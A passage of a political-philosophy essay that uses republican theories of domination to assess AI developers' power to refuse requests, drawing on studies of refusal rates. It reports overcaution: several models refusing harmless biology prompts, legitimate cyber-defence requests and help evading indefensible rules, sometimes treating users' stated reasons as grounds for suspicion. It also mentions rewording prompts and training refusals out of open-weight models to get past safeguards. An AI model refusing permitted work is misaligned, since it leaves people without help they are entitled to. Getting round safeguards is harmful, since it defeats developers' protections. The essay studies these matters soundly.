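Eighteen of the models were frontier models, and the nineteenth was Llama 3.3 70B, a less advanced model included for comparison. These are the strict refusal rates for eight of them:

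| Model | Harmless target | Borderline target | Dangerous target | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
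| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Overall rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Leaving out Llama raises the bottom of the range only to 0.3%.

A biologist whose request Kimi refused could have gone to Mistral, which refused almost nothing, so she seems to have had a real exit option. But her chances of getting help also seem to have depended mostly on whose model she was using. Even on harmless human proteins, three models refused more than half the time and thirteen refused less than 7% of the time. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a developer's region explained the difference, but they tested only one European model and could easily have missed an effect. After adjusting for the task and the level of risk, they found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others. That figure is very uncertain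 (their more cautious estimate runs from about 6 to 78), but even the low end is a large effect. These differences therefore probably reflect what private companies decided.

Both readings can be right. The biologist depends on the will of whichever company she uses, but she can escape it by switching because companies disagree about what to refuse. To do that, she has to know which company to switch to. Developers advertise low rates of mistaken refusal, but Weidener and colleagues point out that no shared evidence supported these claims for scientific work. The policies also change. Refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a laboratory that had built its software around the older model could upgrade and find that steps that used to work now stopped the whole process.

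The benchmark recorded whether models helped but didn't measure how good the help was. The refusals it recorded were meant to prevent biological harm, and assistants may well differ more or less in refusals meant to protect self-government, such as those about ballots and councils.

### When rivals refuse together

Suppose five assistants each refuse a certain kind of request 75% of the time. If their refusals are independent, the chance that all five refuse is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so a user who tries them in turn will get help about 76% of the time. If they always refuse the same requests, she will get help only 25% of the time, even though each assistant is no stricter than before.

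Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused 75.0% of the time on the RefusalBench prompts. If their refusals had been independent, both would have refused the same prompt about 56% of the time. Instead, going by what each did in most of its five attempts, they refused exactly the same prompts. However, they are two versions of one company's model, not rivals. The results between companies are mixed. Grok 4.20 refused less often than the Claude models but tended to get stricter in the same places, whereas DeepSeek R1's few refusals were mostly on different prompts from Claude's.

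However their refusals overlap, five assistants can't all refuse the same prompt more often than the most permissive one does. With Mistral Large 3 among the five, the chance that they all refuse one of these biology prompts is at most about 0.4%. A single dissenting company can leave users with an alternative, so an industry standard or a law would matter more to them than one developer's strictness.

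Several developers would probably dominate users as a group if they shared a list of people to turn away and each counted on the others to honour it. Pettit gives the example of a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a newcomer when each knows that the others would back him up if he told the newcomer to get out. Developers that just happen to refuse the same things don't meet this condition.

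Refusing the mayor's aide protects the town only if he can't get help from another assistant. But in that situation, the clerk with a harmless repair to make can't get help elsewhere either. The ballot case is easier, because an assistant that declines to vote on someone's behalf may prompt her to think again, even if a rival would have done it. The refusal can therefore do some good while leaving her free to use another assistant.

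Open-weight models make it much harder to block a user's exit. The developer publishes the trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Nobody can then close that person's account, put a classifier in front of the model or quietly weaken its answers. The copy keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but a user with some skill can train them out. Llama 3.3 70B is an open-weight model, and so is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which refused 2.7% of the time.

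Most people lack the machines or skill to run an open model themselves, though, and will rent one from a hosting company, which can add its own filters. A model that someone can run at home may also be weaker than the one she left. The aide can download it too. On a separate set of 15 prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse, Llama refused once in 75 attempts. A republican who relies on open models to free users from developers must either accept this or ask the state to restrict the models, in which case the state's power would also need a check.

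For an ordinary user of a chat assistant, the developer's power to refuse openly is probably too easy to escape to be serious domination. The case for calling it domination is much stronger when an employer or a public office has chosen the assistant for the user. It is also stronger when the developer hides its use of this power, because users who don't know an answer was weakened can't leave over it.

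### Only the odds

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who count only prevention as interference, would reach a similar verdict more directly. On their view, as Moen describes it, a power that its holder never uses takes away none of a person's particular freedoms. It can still reduce her overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to her and on how likely other people are to block them. So a developer's power matters only as far as it is likely to lead to prevention. A rule that blocks one request in three thousand barely reduces users' overall freedom, but one that blocks most requests reduces it a lot unless a rival developer will help.

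Pettit agrees that the likelihood of interference matters, but he considers being under somebody's power a separate complaint that a lower likelihood doesn't remove. A user whose developer could secretly weaken the answers she gets still has that complaint, even if the developer hardly ever does so.

The reaction to Fable gives Pettit some support. If people cared only about the odds of interference, a policy that affected 0.03% of traffic should have passed almost unnoticed. But some of the anger was about dishonesty, which Carter and Kramer can condemn without calling it a loss of freedom.

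With these filters, a republican can also answer the charge in *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* that Pettit's premises imply that most people are slaves, because having a choice among thirteen developers is not much like slavery. But the republican must then admit that much of this verdict depends on this year's market conditions.

### Standing and rank

Dorothea Gädeke holds that domination depends on a social order that gives people unequal standing, so even a real power to interfere isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. For the moment the robber can do what he likes to his victim, but on Gädeke's account he has only "an opportunistic capacity to interfere" and doesn't dominate him, because law and custom treat the robber as property and the slaveholder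 as a citizen.

A developer's power isn't opportunistic, since it lasts and has the backing of property and contract law. But those laws don't give users an inferior status, and a judge who asks a forbidden question gets the same refusal as a cleaner, which counts against the charge of domination. Access that depended on who someone was would support the charge, and Anthropic moved slightly towards this when it reserved Mythos for vetted partners. Pettit, however, doesn't think domination requires inferior social status. In his view, someone with little power in general can still dominate when chance gives him the opportunity, as a mugger does.

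Niko Kolodny's theory gives the least support to the charge that developers dominate users. He thinks people's main objection to slavery and caste is to ranking below another person, which he calls subordination. Only individuals can rank above or below one another, so to say that a company ranks above its customers would be "a kind of category mistake". Even between individuals, unequal power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if, for example, it is brief, limited to a few matters, or easy to escape. A user who can quickly switch assistants therefore has little to complain about.

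A user might still have a complaint against the company's staff. Kolodny says that the state is other people "when the robes and badges are stripped away", and that citizens can object to ranking below the officials who make its decisions. Users could object in the same way to ranking below the people who write an assistant's guidelines. One of Kolodny's conditions for officials is that their decisions also apply to them. Jeremy Howard's complaint about Fable was, in effect, that Anthropic failed this condition, because it would keep using its best model for research it was hindering elsewhere.

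Pettit grants that a company can't outrank a person, but he doesn't think this matters, because a slave chiefly minds being at the master's mercy, and people can be at the mercy of a corporation too. He adds that subordination, as Kolodny describes it, exists only if the people involved register the power, whereas domination doesn't depend on anyone's feelings in this way. His example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, she would no longer be subordinated to him, but she would still need his permission.

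This reply works well against hidden refusals. On Pettit's reading of the theory, an engineer isn't subordinated if she never learns that her answer was weaker than it should have been, yet users objected to hidden refusals more than to any other policy. The reply works less well against the point about escape. Pettit lists divorce among the protections that law can offer, and Taylor quotes him as saying that in a good labour market nobody would be "at the mercy of a master".

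### Rewording the question

People who live under someone's power often learn to flatter him. On the non-interference view, they seem to gain freedom by doing so, which Pettit calls "liberation by ingratiation." Kramer replies with an example, which Moen retells, in which Barry, a large bully, won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest fawns on him. Kramer argues that fawning gives Ernest no new freedom, because he was already free to fawn first and eat later.

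Users of assistants sometimes do something that looks similar. A novelist whose question about poison is refused tries again, mentioning her publisher and leaving out the word "lethal". She mostly isn't fawning, because a classifier can't be flattered and the fact that she is writing a novel is relevant to her request. Ernest has no such fact to offer. Rewording gets closer to ingratiation when users add words that carry no information, such as an apology or a promise to be responsible, only because those words help get the request granted.

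Earlier research that Weidener and colleagues cite found that rephrasing alone can substantially change refusal rates, so users have some reason to learn which phrasings work. Vouching for the user is less reliable. In a smaller test with 36 prompts and five models, Weidener and colleagues added an instruction describing the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models still refused every prompt about a borderline or dangerous target. This is frustrating for a real researcher, but it also means that she gains nothing by pleading, whereas Barry relents for people who please him. The test is limited as evidence about ingratiation because the vouching came from the standing instructions, not the user, and nobody observed what real people do after a refusal.

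Avoiding a subject is more worrying than rewording. A user who has received a warning about her account may stop asking about the subject, including questions that the assistant would have answered. A benchmark can't record this, because she never sends the request. If Pettit's employee keeps quiet in case his boss minds, she is in much the same position. Under the eyeball test, it matters whether she has good reason for her caution. She is being timid if losing the account would only mean spending an afternoon setting up another, but she has good reason to keep quiet if she would lose half a book with it and can't find out which questions would put the account at risk.

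## Does a protective purpose make a refusal non-arbitrary?

The developer's best defence is that its refusals serve the people they affect. It won't complete the voter's ballot because she has an interest in casting her own vote, and it won't help the mayor's aide because the whole town has an interest in an honest council. Pettit now holds that power is arbitrary whenever the people under it have no check on it. A good purpose is not a check, so on his view this defence seems hopeless. But Pettit used to describe the check in terms of people's interests, and Frank Lovett, another leading republican theorist, thinks that publicly known rules can be enough. A protective purpose might count for more on either of these views.

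### Forced to serve her interests

In his 1997 book, Pettit held that interference is non-arbitrary when something forces the interferer to track the interests of the person who suffers it, so that the interference would change if her interests did. The relevant interests are the ones she is disposed to avow. In *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, Pettit calls these "avowal-ready" and distinguishes them from "avowal-worthy" interests, the ones she ought to avow. He compares the interferer to Ulysses' sailors, who kept him tied to the mast because he had told them to.

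Suppose someone had asked the voter a month before the election whether she wanted software to choose her councillor. If she had said no, the refusal would fit an interest she was ready to avow. But she might have said that local elections bored her and that a machine would choose better than she could. The assistant refuses her in either case, so its refusal doesn't depend on her judgment.

A refusal that matched every user's wishes could still fail Pettit's test, which requires that power be forced to track people's interests. Pettit corrects a critic, Christopher McMahon, for leaving out the word "forced", because power might track those interests by luck. For example, a developer whose staff happened to share their users' values would track users' interests until those staff left.

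McMahon also thought that when reasonable people disagree about a policy, approval by a proper government procedure is enough to make it non-arbitrary. Pettit thinks a proper procedure will probably approve a policy because the policy is already non-arbitrary, and that the approval doesn't make it so. A developer that defends a refusal by describing how carefully its ethics team considered it is relying on McMahon's view, but the team's review isn't a government procedure.

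For Pettit, the state's interference is non-arbitrary only if it tracks the interests that citizens share, but a private party's must track those of the person it interferes with. So a company can't justify interfering with the voter by saying that democracy works better when people choose for themselves, or with the aide by pointing to the townspeople, since his interests conflict with theirs. This matters little while the assistant declines openly, which is hardly interference at all. But if the developer secretly sabotaged the aide's software, on Pettit's account that would be arbitrary interference however much the town gained, and only a body that the townspeople controlled could do it non-arbitrarily.

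Even a state may lack the authority to protect people. Pettit imagines a society where, because of a widely shared religious belief, people accept husbands' power over their wives and wouldn't avow a common interest in reducing it. He concludes that the state isn't authorised to reduce that power. If he's right, a company can hardly have a better claim to protect voters from depending on software when they don't mind depending on it.

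Many readers will take the case of the wives as a reason to reject the theory. People who live under someone's power may learn to approve of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an account based on what people actually value makes it hard to count those won over by propaganda as dominated. Pettit's partial answer is to describe the wives as still dominated, presumably because nothing would force their husbands to give way if the wives stopped approving, and to deny only that the state may step in.

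### Good for all of us

The other option is to count people's actual interests, whether or not they would avow them. Samuel Arnold and John Harris take roughly this approach, which they regard as Pettit's earliest and best view. They hold that power is non-arbitrary when it tracks the public's interests, meaning what is "good for all of us" as citizens.

This version favours the developer most. If citizens share any interests, stopping a single office from secretly overriding their council is one of them. The ballot case is less clear. Everyone may be better off when people fill in their own ballots, but a voter who can't tell the candidates apart might do the town more good by taking advice from software.

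Lovett objects that this version makes the concept of domination redundant, because once we know what the common good is, we can ask whether a power serves it without also asking whether the power is arbitrary. People also disagree about the common good, so those who lose the argument will feel that somebody else's will has prevailed. The reply to Lovett is that knowing the common good doesn't tell us what would make the powerful go on serving it. That seems right, but it undermines the developer's claim that a protective purpose makes its refusals non-arbitrary, since a developer that serves the public because it wants to is in the same position as a master who is kind because he wants to be.

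### Do refusals follow people's interests?

A developer that defends its models' refusals by appealing to people's interests should at least show that the refusals track those interests. Two studies from 2026 suggest that refusals often don't, though neither measured refusals meant to protect self-government.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested what happens when people ask for help breaking rules that don't deserve obedience. They had an AI model write 1,290 requests from imaginary users, each of whom wants to get round a rule. Sometimes the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was absurd or unfair, it was applied unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break a good rule. The authorities ranged from governments and armies to landlords, schools and clubs. A control group of requests concerned fair rules, properly applied, which a good assistant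 should not help anyone evade. An automated check removed cases in which a moderate, impartial person might have defended the rule.

The researchers sent these requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and GPT-5.4 sorted the answers without being told which model had written them. The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade indefensible rules and about 96% of the control requests, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. Danger explains part of the result, because many requests called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm, such as how to break into a computer. But when the researchers excluded those requests, the models still declined 59.6% of the rest.

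In 57.5% of the cases with an indefensible rule, the models' responses discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, compared with only 4.5% of the control cases. Yet more than half of the refusals included such a discussion, so a model could identify what was wrong with a rule and still refuse to help. Making the models more permissive wouldn't solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about indefensible rules, the highest rate, but it also helped with a third of the control requests.

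The 75.4% figure includes deflections, in which the model offered sympathy, general information or a legal route, so it is less damning than it sounds. A tenant may be better off learning how to appeal than how to deceive her landlord, though the requests were written so that such advice wouldn't satisfy them. The evidence is also limited because no real person made the requests and a model, GPT-5.4, judged the answers. Human reviewers who checked 200 answers nearly always agreed with GPT-5.4 about whether the model had helped, but GPT-5.4 credited models with discussing the rule more often than the reviewers did, so the 57.5% figure is probably too high.

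Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from students in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. Three models released in 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system (closing off the ways into it) and none of the requests for help reading logs.

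The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in an authorised competition, compared with 11.6% of prompts without such an explanation. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate such explanations with people who lie to get round safeguards.

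When a user explains what she is doing and why, she gives the model the closest thing to an avowed interest that it receives. These models seem to have treated such explanations as a reason for suspicion. Newer models may do better, and the researchers identified refusals only roughly, by searching for stock phrases.

Neither percentage is an estimate of how often protective refusals go wrong. In one of Pattison and colleagues' cases, a journalist is trying to evade an authoritarian government's censors, and a model that declines to help leaves the censors' power intact, which is almost the reverse of a protective refusal. Still, developers train protective refusals by much the same methods, so the clerk repairing the council's voting system has some reason to worry. Even a better record would show only that refusals track people's interests, not that anything forces them to, so it would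 not settle the matter in the developer's favour.

### A foundation that saves lives

Blunt (2022), in *The Gates Foundation, global health, and domination*, argues that the foundation is a source of domination even though Bill and Melinda Gates have been credited with saving 122 million lives through it. It was then giving away about $5 billion a year, roughly what Canada spends on overseas development. The two founders controlled the endowment, and the people whose health depended on their choices could not remove them.

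Blunt doesn't need to show that the foundation does harm. He notes that defenders of slavery also appealed to good intentions and good results. The slave-owner James Henry Hammond, for example, claimed that free workers were exploited more than slaves. Blunt then imagines a wealthy benefactor, known for keeping promises, who offers to make you richer than you could ever hope to be if you agree to be a slave. The benefactor promises that your slavery will be a formality and that you can do as you like. Blunt suspects you would say no.

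The foundation also strongly influences what other people count as good work. It has favoured vaccines and other technology over sanitation and public health systems. Whether or not that was wise, families in poor countries had little say in it. Similarly, a developer that refuses requests in the name of self-government has to decide what self-government requires. It might decide that people must complete their own ballots but needn't write their own letters to the council, while some voters would decide the reverse.

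One weakness in the comparison is that Blunt counts power as domination only if people depend on it and can't resist it without undue hardship. A voter who can write unaided or switch to one of several other assistants isn't in that position, unlike a clinic that needs the foundation's money. Blunt doubts that a market of rival foundations would help, because similar people with similar ideas run them all. That could become true of AI developers too, but at least in biology, their models still differ enormously in what they refuse.

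Some admirers of the foundation would reply that saving lives matters more than avoiding domination. Blunt allows that this is plausible for anyone who cares only about efficient help. Republicans needn't treat freedom as the only good, so a developer could say that its power is arbitrary but worth having. That may well be true of the power to refuse the aide, but a developer that says so can no longer claim that its good purpose makes the power non-arbitrary.

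### Nurses and parents

Feminist critics object that this kind of reasoning condemns people who look after others. A nurse who cleans a wound could infect it, and a man helping his elderly mother downstairs could push her. If the unchecked ability to interfere is domination, even a devoted carer dominates the person in her care. Pettit accepts something close to this. He holds that in a state of nature, where there is no law, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do.

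The critics have proposed ways to avoid this. Marilyn Friedman would count someone as dominating others only if she actually interferes arbitrarily or tries to, and Eva Kittay would say that unequal power dominates only when its holder abuses it. Under either proposal, a developer whose refusals were well meant and sensible would not count as dominating anyone. But as Victoria Costa points out, a wife who escapes interference by flattering or avoiding her husband would no longer count as dominated either, and feminists have good reason to want a theory that covers her.

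Republicans can also reply that a nurse doesn't have the power to infect the wound at will. She is physically able to do it, but she would risk her job and her liberty. Laws against abuse within families work in the same way. A developer faces fewer penalties of this kind, and doesn't risk prison for training an assistant to refuse too much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's other entry on the subject, *Republicanism*, also replies that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without every part of it being valuable. To show that arbitrary power is sometimes good, the critic would have to show that family life would be worse if parents had less arbitrary power and nothing else changed. But laws giving children rights took away some of that power and improved family life.

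The same question is a fair test for developers. Would an assistant be worse if its developer had less discretion over refusals? In the council case it might be, because a developer that had to justify every refusal to outsiders could end up teaching people like the aide how to get round the refusals. In the ballot case it's hard to see what anyone would lose, since a voter, unlike an infant, can manage without somebody having power over her.

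### Rules that everybody knows

If the law is what makes a nurse's power tolerable, perhaps it doesn't matter who wrote it, so long as it binds her. Lovett similarly holds that power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. People under such power, unlike slaves, know what to expect from it.

Lovett, in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, tests the idea on a hard case in which one group has gained so much power that it can treat the others as it likes. The others are too weak to challenge this, so they ask only that the group write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks this arrangement reduces domination. He has even written that Jim Crow and apartheid might have ceased to be dominating if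 their officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, though both would still have been oppressive.

Most republicans find this hard to accept. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, compares it to a robbery. A gunman tells a passer-by "your money or your life", and promises not to shoot if he gets the money. An accomplice stands by with a rubber cosh, ready to hit the gunman if he breaks his promise. The passer-by now knows the rule and can rely on somebody to enforce it, but it would be strange to say that he is no longer dominated, because he had no say in whether there would be a robbery.

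Lovett replies that domination isn't the only thing that can be wrong with a society, so we can condemn a rule-bound apartheid as unjust without also calling it domination. He adds that if non-domination simply meant democratic control, the claim that democracy reduces domination would be true only by definition. Blunt isn't persuaded, because the privileged group still decides alone what the others may do, and the others can't revise or dispute its decision.

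A position between them is possible. Christopher McCammon explains why even unjust rules help, with the example of a rule that lets a man put his victim in the stocks but forbids him to whip her. He no longer decides alone what happens to her. Yet if only his friends helped make the rule, the decision has just moved from him to a group of men. Lovett (2022) now makes the more modest claim that almost any public constraint on someone's ability to frustrate other people's choices can reduce domination, so domination is a matter of degree.

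### What the developers have written down

Anthropic issued a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In most of it, the company explains the values it wants Claude to have and asks it to use judgment, which Anthropic generally prefers to strict rules. But it also sets a few absolute limits, one of which forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power over a society. In less drastic cases, Claude is supposed to consider, as a republican might, whether people are seeking power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

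The Model Spec, which OpenAI first published in 2024 and has revised several times, reads more like a rulebook, with many worked examples. OpenAI's top-level rules outrank any instructions from businesses or users. In a 2025 version, the company also pledged not to let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

On Lovett's account, publishing these documents counts in the developers' favour, because users can read them and journalists can compare them with what the models do. Lovett also accepts known goals in place of rules, so Anthropic's preference for judgment doesn't by itself make its models' refusals arbitrary. Central banks also have wide discretion, which republicans can accept as long as the bankers must answer to a shared understanding of its purpose.

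But a voter could read both documents in full and probably still not know whether either company's assistant would complete her ballot. The models also don't always behave as their developers intend. In the cyber-defence study, models gave less help to people who explained their work, and it is hard to imagine a developer publishing that as a rule.

The larger difficulty is that each company can change its document whenever it likes. Both have sought outside opinions, but neither has to follow them. Users can't ask an independent judge to hold either company to its document. A regulator might act against a company that lied to its customers about its product, but this would check lying, not refusals. Lovett's privileged group accepted judges, which gave its victims more than these users have. Republicans generally deny that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves, as Lovett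 did in his 2010 book.

The Fable episode shows how little a developer's own rules may bind it. In the constitution, Anthropic told Claude to be open about declining and never to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Five months later, the company announced that it would secretly weaken some of Fable's answers itself. Arguably it broke no rule, because the constitution governs the model's conduct and Anthropic was altering the model from outside. But a rule doesn't reliably constrain a developer that can get around it so easily. Public anger stopped the policy, and no rule had set in advance how much anger that would take.

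An independent court or regulator with the power to hold developers to their published rules would satisfy Lovett's test. It could do so even if users had no influence over the rules and the rules suited the developers very well. Anyone who thinks users would still have a complaint needs a stronger test than Lovett's.

### Who holds the key?

Pettit's later account supplies a test by requiring that people control the interference they suffer. The friend who keeps the key to the drinker's alcohol cupboard passes because he follows the drinker's instructions, and he would pass even if he had no interest in the task.

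On this account, a regulator is enough only if the people affected control it. Blunt makes this point about the Gates Foundation, which answers to the American government, though many of the people it affects live in poorer countries and can't vote in America. An American agency that regulated refusals would leave a voter in Nairobi under two powers she didn't control.

Critics object that hardly anybody literally controls a state. One vote almost never changes a result, so if non-domination requires control, even the citizens of a good democracy are dominated. Republicans usually reply that an equal share of control is enough. But if it is enough because it is fair, the theory depends on a moral judgment, which Pettit had hoped to avoid. He can answer that whether citizens have equal shares is a question of fact, whatever we think of its fairness. However this dispute ends, it doesn't help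 developers much, because users have no share in deciding what an assistant refuses, and any plausible theory of control requires some share.

Pettit allows that something inside an agent can remove its power of interference, but only if it disables the agent as a deep-seated neurosis would. A developer that can retrain its model next month isn't disabled in this way, so it keeps that power even if it has trained the refusals so deeply into the model that its staff can't override them at will.

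A protective refusal can pass the test, though, if the user asks for it. Suppose the voter worries in March that by November she will be tired and tempted to let software choose for her. If she tells the assistant in advance to refuse her, and it refuses because she told it to, she is in the drinker's position and has no master. The developer could offer this as a setting that she can switch on, and switch off with a day's notice.

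The setting might protect the same vote as the developer's policy does now, but voters who didn't want the protection could do without it. This won't work for the council, because the aide would never switch on a setting that stops him. If anyone is to control the refusal that protects the town, it must be someone other than the person the assistant refuses.

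## Who would have to control a refusal, the user or the public?

Republican theorists want the people affected by an interference to control it, but a refusal can affect more than one group. The assistant's refusal to complete the voter's ballot mainly affects her, while its refusal to help the mayor's aide affects several thousand townspeople who have never heard of his plan, as well as him. If a refusal counted as controlled only when everyone it affected agreed to it, the aide could veto the refusal that protects the town.

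### The aide gets no veto

Under Pettit's theory, the aide has no veto. As Simpson explains it, a citizen controls the state's interference with her when she has an equal share of influence over government. She can't demand a larger share, because she would then dominate the others. Burglars, for example, get the same vote as anyone else on the law against burglary, but the law doesn't require their consent. If it did, householders would be at their mercy.

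The voter should therefore control the ballot refusal, while the townspeople, including the aide, should share control of the council refusal. One test of this control is whether the assistant would stop refusing if they changed their minds. If the voter decided that she wanted the help after all, the assistant would have to give it. If the town voted, openly and lawfully, to let the mayor override the council during a flood, the assistant would have to help build the system, because refusing would mean protecting the townspeople from their own decision.

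Some refusals protect the user and other people at once. Several countries and American states forbid voters to photograph their marked ballots, even if they don't mind who sees them, because vote-buyers and bullying employers could otherwise demand the photograph as proof. Someone could defend an AI's refusal to choose a user's candidate in a similar way, since a developer could decide an election if a million voters let its software choose their councillor, even though one voter doing so does little harm. This argument is reasonable, but it appeals to other citizens' interests, so they would have to authorise the refusal, and a developer can't do that on their behalf.

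The clerk who is repairing the council's voting system is a harder case. He threatens nobody, and the refusal hurts him only by mistake. Yet he can't have a veto either, because the aide could claim it by pretending to be a clerk. He can have only the same share of control as the other townspeople, and some way to appeal.

### Handing over the key

The model for refusals that protect only the user is an example from Pettit's *On the People's Terms*, in which a drinker gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard. As Simpson explains the theory, something outside the friend must hold him to the drinker's instructions, because Pettit doesn't count even a sincere belief that cheating would be wrong as a sufficient check. The friend in the example has only made a promise, but the drinker presumably has other protection, since he owns the cupboard and could call a locksmith if the friend kept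 the key for a month.

When a voter chooses a setting that makes an assistant refuse some of her questions, the developer still decides which settings to offer and what each one covers. The developer could extend the setting to questions about party manifestos in its next update, or withdraw it a week before the election. She controls the refusal only if the developer has to keep to the terms she accepted, for instance because a court would enforce them as part of her contract.

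Today's products offer her little of this. Most assistants let users save standing instructions, so she could write "never choose a candidate for me", but she could delete it in seconds on election night. Parental controls and workplace settings can be harder to undo, but the parent or employer controls them. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) mentions the company's investment in letting people customise its models, within safety limits that OpenAI sets. No major assistant seems to offer, as a standard feature, a restriction that a user can place on herself and can't remove at once.

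Gambling companies already have to honour such a lock. In Britain, a gambler can register with GAMSTOP, a scheme that bars her from every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years. She can't cancel early, and the websites can't let her back in, because their licences require them to take part. Her exclusion therefore doesn't depend on the companies' will. But she may no longer control a ban she chose four years ago and can't lift. Pettit's drinker avoids this problem because he never has to wait more than a day, and a voter would probably need a lock only until the polls closed.

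A developer may object that the people who most need the lock won't switch it on. The developer could instead switch it on for everyone and let people switch it off. The voter would then face a refusal she never asked for, but if she could lift it immediately, it would be little more than a request to confirm her choice. A republican could probably accept that, as long as the voter knew she could switch the lock off. OpenAI calls its models' defaults powerful, presumably because many people never change them.

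### How a public controls a state

A town can't hand over a key as one person can, because its members will disagree about what to do with it. Pettit faces the same difficulty with states. In his chapter on legitimacy, he rejects the idea that a state may rule because it benefits its citizens, or because its officials are expert and fair-minded. A kindly master could claim both. He thinks citizens must share equally in imposing "a controlling discipline" on what the state does in their name, though he doesn't require each of them to consent to the state or all of them to command it together.

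Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* quotes Pettit's requirement that, to control a process, people must both influence it and use that influence to push it in a direction they want. A heckler, for example, influences a speech but doesn't control it, because the speaker still decides what it is about.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit describes three powers with which a state could dominate its citizens. Corralling power is the power to keep people in the country by force, and a secure constitutional right to leave removes it. Everyone still has to live under some state, but Pettit attributes that to history rather than to any particular state. Discriminatory power is the power to treat like cases differently. Citizens can check it by insisting on general, stable and public laws that officials apply uniformly, and they will probably need independent courts as well. Discretionary power is the power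 to choose whatever laws the state likes, which it might still have even if it let people leave and treated them all alike. Citizens check this power by electing representatives and by challenging decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

If citizens share equally in an adequate system of such checks, the state's decisions can pass the tough-luck test. Pettit's example is a decision to build a prison in somebody's backyard. She may hate the decision, but it passes if the system, working properly, would have put the prison there anyway, even if some official was also pleased to annoy her. Her own opinion doesn't settle whether it passes, because she may wrongly believe that the authorities targeted her. She can still campaign to get the prison moved.

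### A developer put to the same tests

| | In a state | What checks it | In a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corralling power | Keeping people in the country by force | A secure right to leave | Mostly absent, unless an employer or public office chose the assistant |
| Discriminatory power | Treating like cases differently at will | General, stable, public rules and independent courts | Laws against discrimination rule out some of it, but the developer can exempt favoured customers and change a filter overnight |
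| Discretionary power | Choosing the rules that apply to everyone | Elections and public challenge | No vote checks it, though the press and customers can complain |
| Tough-luck test | Losers have reason to see bad luck, not ill will or indifference | An equal share in a system that checks all three powers | Fails, because users have no such share |

The voter might still call it bad luck that the assistant won't complete her ballot, since the developer has nothing against her and earns no money by refusing. But Pettit's test also covers indifference, and a developer that keeps refusing clerks because checking their requests would cost too much is indifferent to them. The researchers whom Anthropic planned to hinder with Fable had a stronger complaint, because some of them worked for its rivals and Anthropic stood to gain.

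This test may be too strict for a company's dealings with its customers. States need strict controls because people can't easily leave them, but users can usually leave a developer, just as a newsagent's customers can shop elsewhere. When leaving is easy, the other powers in the table matter much less. But the townspeople in the council case aren't customers. Whether the aide gets his software depends on what developers refuse, and the townspeople can't protect themselves from a bad policy by switching to another assistant.

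### If the law required the refusal

Suppose a national legislature banned AI services from helping anyone to override an elected council in secret. The aide would get the same refusal as before, but the choice would no longer belong to the developer. It would belong to a legislature over which he and the townspeople had equal influence. Pettit, in *On the People's Terms*, argues that state coercion doesn't dominate people who share equally in controlling those in power. So a refusal required by law could be free of domination even if the company's own identical policy is not. This depends on citizens actually sharing that control, and in a dictatorship the same kind of law would make the assistant an instrument of the dictator.

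A ban on AIs completing ballots could pass too, and a voter who wanted the help would have lost fairly. But the ban would take the help away from every voter to protect those who might regret using it, while a lock would protect those who wanted protection and leave the help available to everyone else. The legislature would also have to make an exception for blind voters.

Jonah Goldwater, who defends the view of freedom as non-interference, thinks regulations interfere with people but, in the cases republicans discuss, prevent greater interference. By that reasoning, a refusal that stops the same requests has the same effect on people's freedom whether a legislature or a company wrote it. A republican will answer that the company could drop its policy at any time without asking the public.

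Any such law would leave some decisions to the developer. Banks have a legal duty to watch for money laundering, and some close the accounts of customers who merely look risky because that is cheaper than investigating them. A developer facing large fines for helping the aide would probably refuse the clerk as well, and the clerk would find it hard to tell that the developer, not the legislature, had made that decision.

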